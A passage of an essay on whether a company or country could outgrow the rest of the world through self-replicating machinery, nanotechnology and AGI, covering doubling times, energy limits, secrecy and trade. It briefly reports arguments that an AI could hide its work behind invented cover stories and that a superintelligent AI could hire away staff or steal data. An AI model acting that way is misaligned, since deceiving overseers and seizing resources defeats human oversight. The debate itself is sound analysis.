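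A stock that doubles every month grows 64-fold in six months, but the total is still small if the initial stock was small. A developer that began with one tonne would have 64 tonnes, and a rival that began six months later with 64 tonnes would draw level immediately. The leader therefore needs a large initial stock as well as a head start.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of productive machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the machinery doubled every month, the company would have $64 trillion after six months, or 14% of the combined total, and $512 trillion after nine.

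Energy could stop this company too. Suppose its machinery costs $20 a kilogram, roughly the price of a car by weight, and takes 100 megajoules a kilogram to make. The company would then need about 30 terawatts in its fifth month, more than the world uses now. In its ninth month it would need almost 490 terawatts, which would require covering about 8% of the world's land with solar film. Binder's film could in theory multiply fast enough, since his power system doubles in 16 days, but the company would need permission to install it.

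With yearly doubling, physical limits would not constrain growth within six months, and the lead would be too small to matter. Even if the rest of the world stopped growing, the company would need a head start of more than eight and a half years to overtake it.

### Whether anyone could keep it secret

A site that uses a gigawatt is hard to hide, since analysts already track large AI data centres from satellites. With daily doubling, a developer that started with a kilogram would have to hide its work for about 20 days before reaching that size. After another two weeks, its machinery would need as much energy as the world now uses, so governments would have to notice and act within those two weeks. With monthly doubling, the developer would have to stay hidden for about two years, and governments would then have 14 months to act.

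Heat would also reveal fast-growing machines. Freitas studied the extreme case in which runaway replicators turn the carbon in living things into copies of themselves. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would take about 20 months. Faster replicators would run hotter, so monitors could detect them sooner. Heat monitoring is less reassuring for the first few hundred tonnes of machines inside a factory than for machines spread across the planet.

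Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could secretly build what it needs. Hanson argued that this will be harder if manufacturing stays spread across specialised plants. Yudkowsky replied that a clever AI could invent cover stories, and that a few proteins ordered from a laboratory might be enough, because the ribosomes in living cells are already general molecular factories. Hanson thought this assumed extreme intelligence, since an AI only a week old would have to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

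Hanson's position looks stronger on current evidence. Even Drexler, who is optimistic about AI and protein design, expects several generations of materials and devices between today's proteins and a nanofactory. Each generation would probably need experiments, equipment and suppliers, and would give outsiders another chance to notice the work.

Brian Wang thought AGI would develop slowly and visibly unless its developer also had molecular nanotechnology. One objection is that nanotechnology would be visible too, because a company that could make stronger materials or better chips would have good reason to sell them long before it had a complete nanofactory. Customers would benefit, competitors would take the products apart, and investors would fund imitators, so much of the gain would spread before the company could take a sudden lead.

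The objection is convincing if nanotechnology develops in many saleable stages, such as Yudkowsky's partly self-copying factories. It is weaker if an AGI takes the technology from the laboratory to a nanofactory within months, because a developer with patient investors could go without sales until then. The early stages have been public so far. For example, CBN Nano Technologies published its first mechanosynthesis while it was still working with single atoms.

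Leading laboratories now have stronger models than the ones they release. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, for example, came from an unreleased model. So a company can evidently keep a powerful system to itself even when outsiders know it exists.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest with robots alone

A country has an advantage over a company because it already has land, power stations and an army. Binder argues that if economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. It would need no workers to make its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small state could outgun a much more populous one.

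The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its production doubled twice while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would rise to 57%:

(4 × 25) ÷ (4 × 25 + 75) = 0.57

A six-month head start would bring it to only 32%. Both figures are optimistic, because Binder expects an economy that has just acquired AGI to take several years to double its total production for the first time.

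If every country then grew at the same steady rate, these shares would stay the same. For one country to leave the rest behind, growth has to keep accelerating, so that larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought article, thinks AGI could cause this, because countries could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. His model is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

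where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose one bloc of countries starts with 60 units and the other with 40. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller one has reached only 100. When the larger bloc reaches 6,000, the smaller has about 118, less than 2% of the total.

Countries that trade grow as one bloc, so a country or alliance would need more than half of world output to leave the others behind. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson also notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The arithmetic works if one part to three becomes eight parts to three.)

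No country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the US government stopped trading with ASML, it would have to rediscover much of what the company knows. Davidson adds numbers to Hanson's argument about trade. He thinks a leading country might accept even a threefold fall in output if growth were fast enough, since at one doubling a year it would recover in about 19 months.

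Davidson sees copying as a bigger obstacle. The leading country has to invent new technology, while others can buy its products and learn from them. American AI companies would also earn the most by selling their AI's labour to places that already have factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. German factories, for example, would then build advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. He concludes that the United States could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries.

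A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that other countries would copy the leader's products too slowly to catch up. If AI made progress 100 times faster in the leading country, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to understand each new product, which would be obsolete by then. The commenter thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world from such a position if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

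Davidson replied that the other countries would have AI too, either rented from American companies or bought from Chinese companies a few months behind. A company like ASML could also refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the second-place developer. The commenter answered that a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by hiring its staff, paying its suppliers or stealing its data. Davidson agreed that a six-month lead might be enough if the leader could gain more than half the world's useful machinery before the others caught up, but he doubted that factories would be doubling in under three months that early.

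The disagreement depends on doubling times, which nanotechnology could shorten. The commenter gave a better than 5% chance that superintelligent AIs could build working nanomachines in under three months by running experiments in perhaps thousands of laboratories at once, and Davidson agreed. A six-month lead would be only a modest advantage if robot factories doubled yearly, but it could be decisive if nanofactories doubled in days.

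Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. China would start from a strong position because its companies already make most of the world's humanoid robots. They also suggest that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That seems too simple, because a country with twice as many people as its rival can produce twice as much without better technology.

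A lead on Earth would be temporary if growth stopped at the limits of land and energy and others then caught up. But a country could keep its advantage indefinitely if it used its lead to expand into space and claim most of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything or only a share in proportion to its economy.

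Binder doubts that countries would hold back voluntarily, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that refused. In "Total Tech Wars", another post from the 2008 exchange, Hanson warned that expecting a fight to the finish can bring one about, since a country that expects it stops sharing and forces its rivals to do the same. Yudkowsky replied that technologies this disruptive would tend to produce a single winner however people talked about them. Export controls make this disagreement matter more, because they push each side to make what it used to buy, which removes some of the dependence on others that makes a sudden lead difficult.
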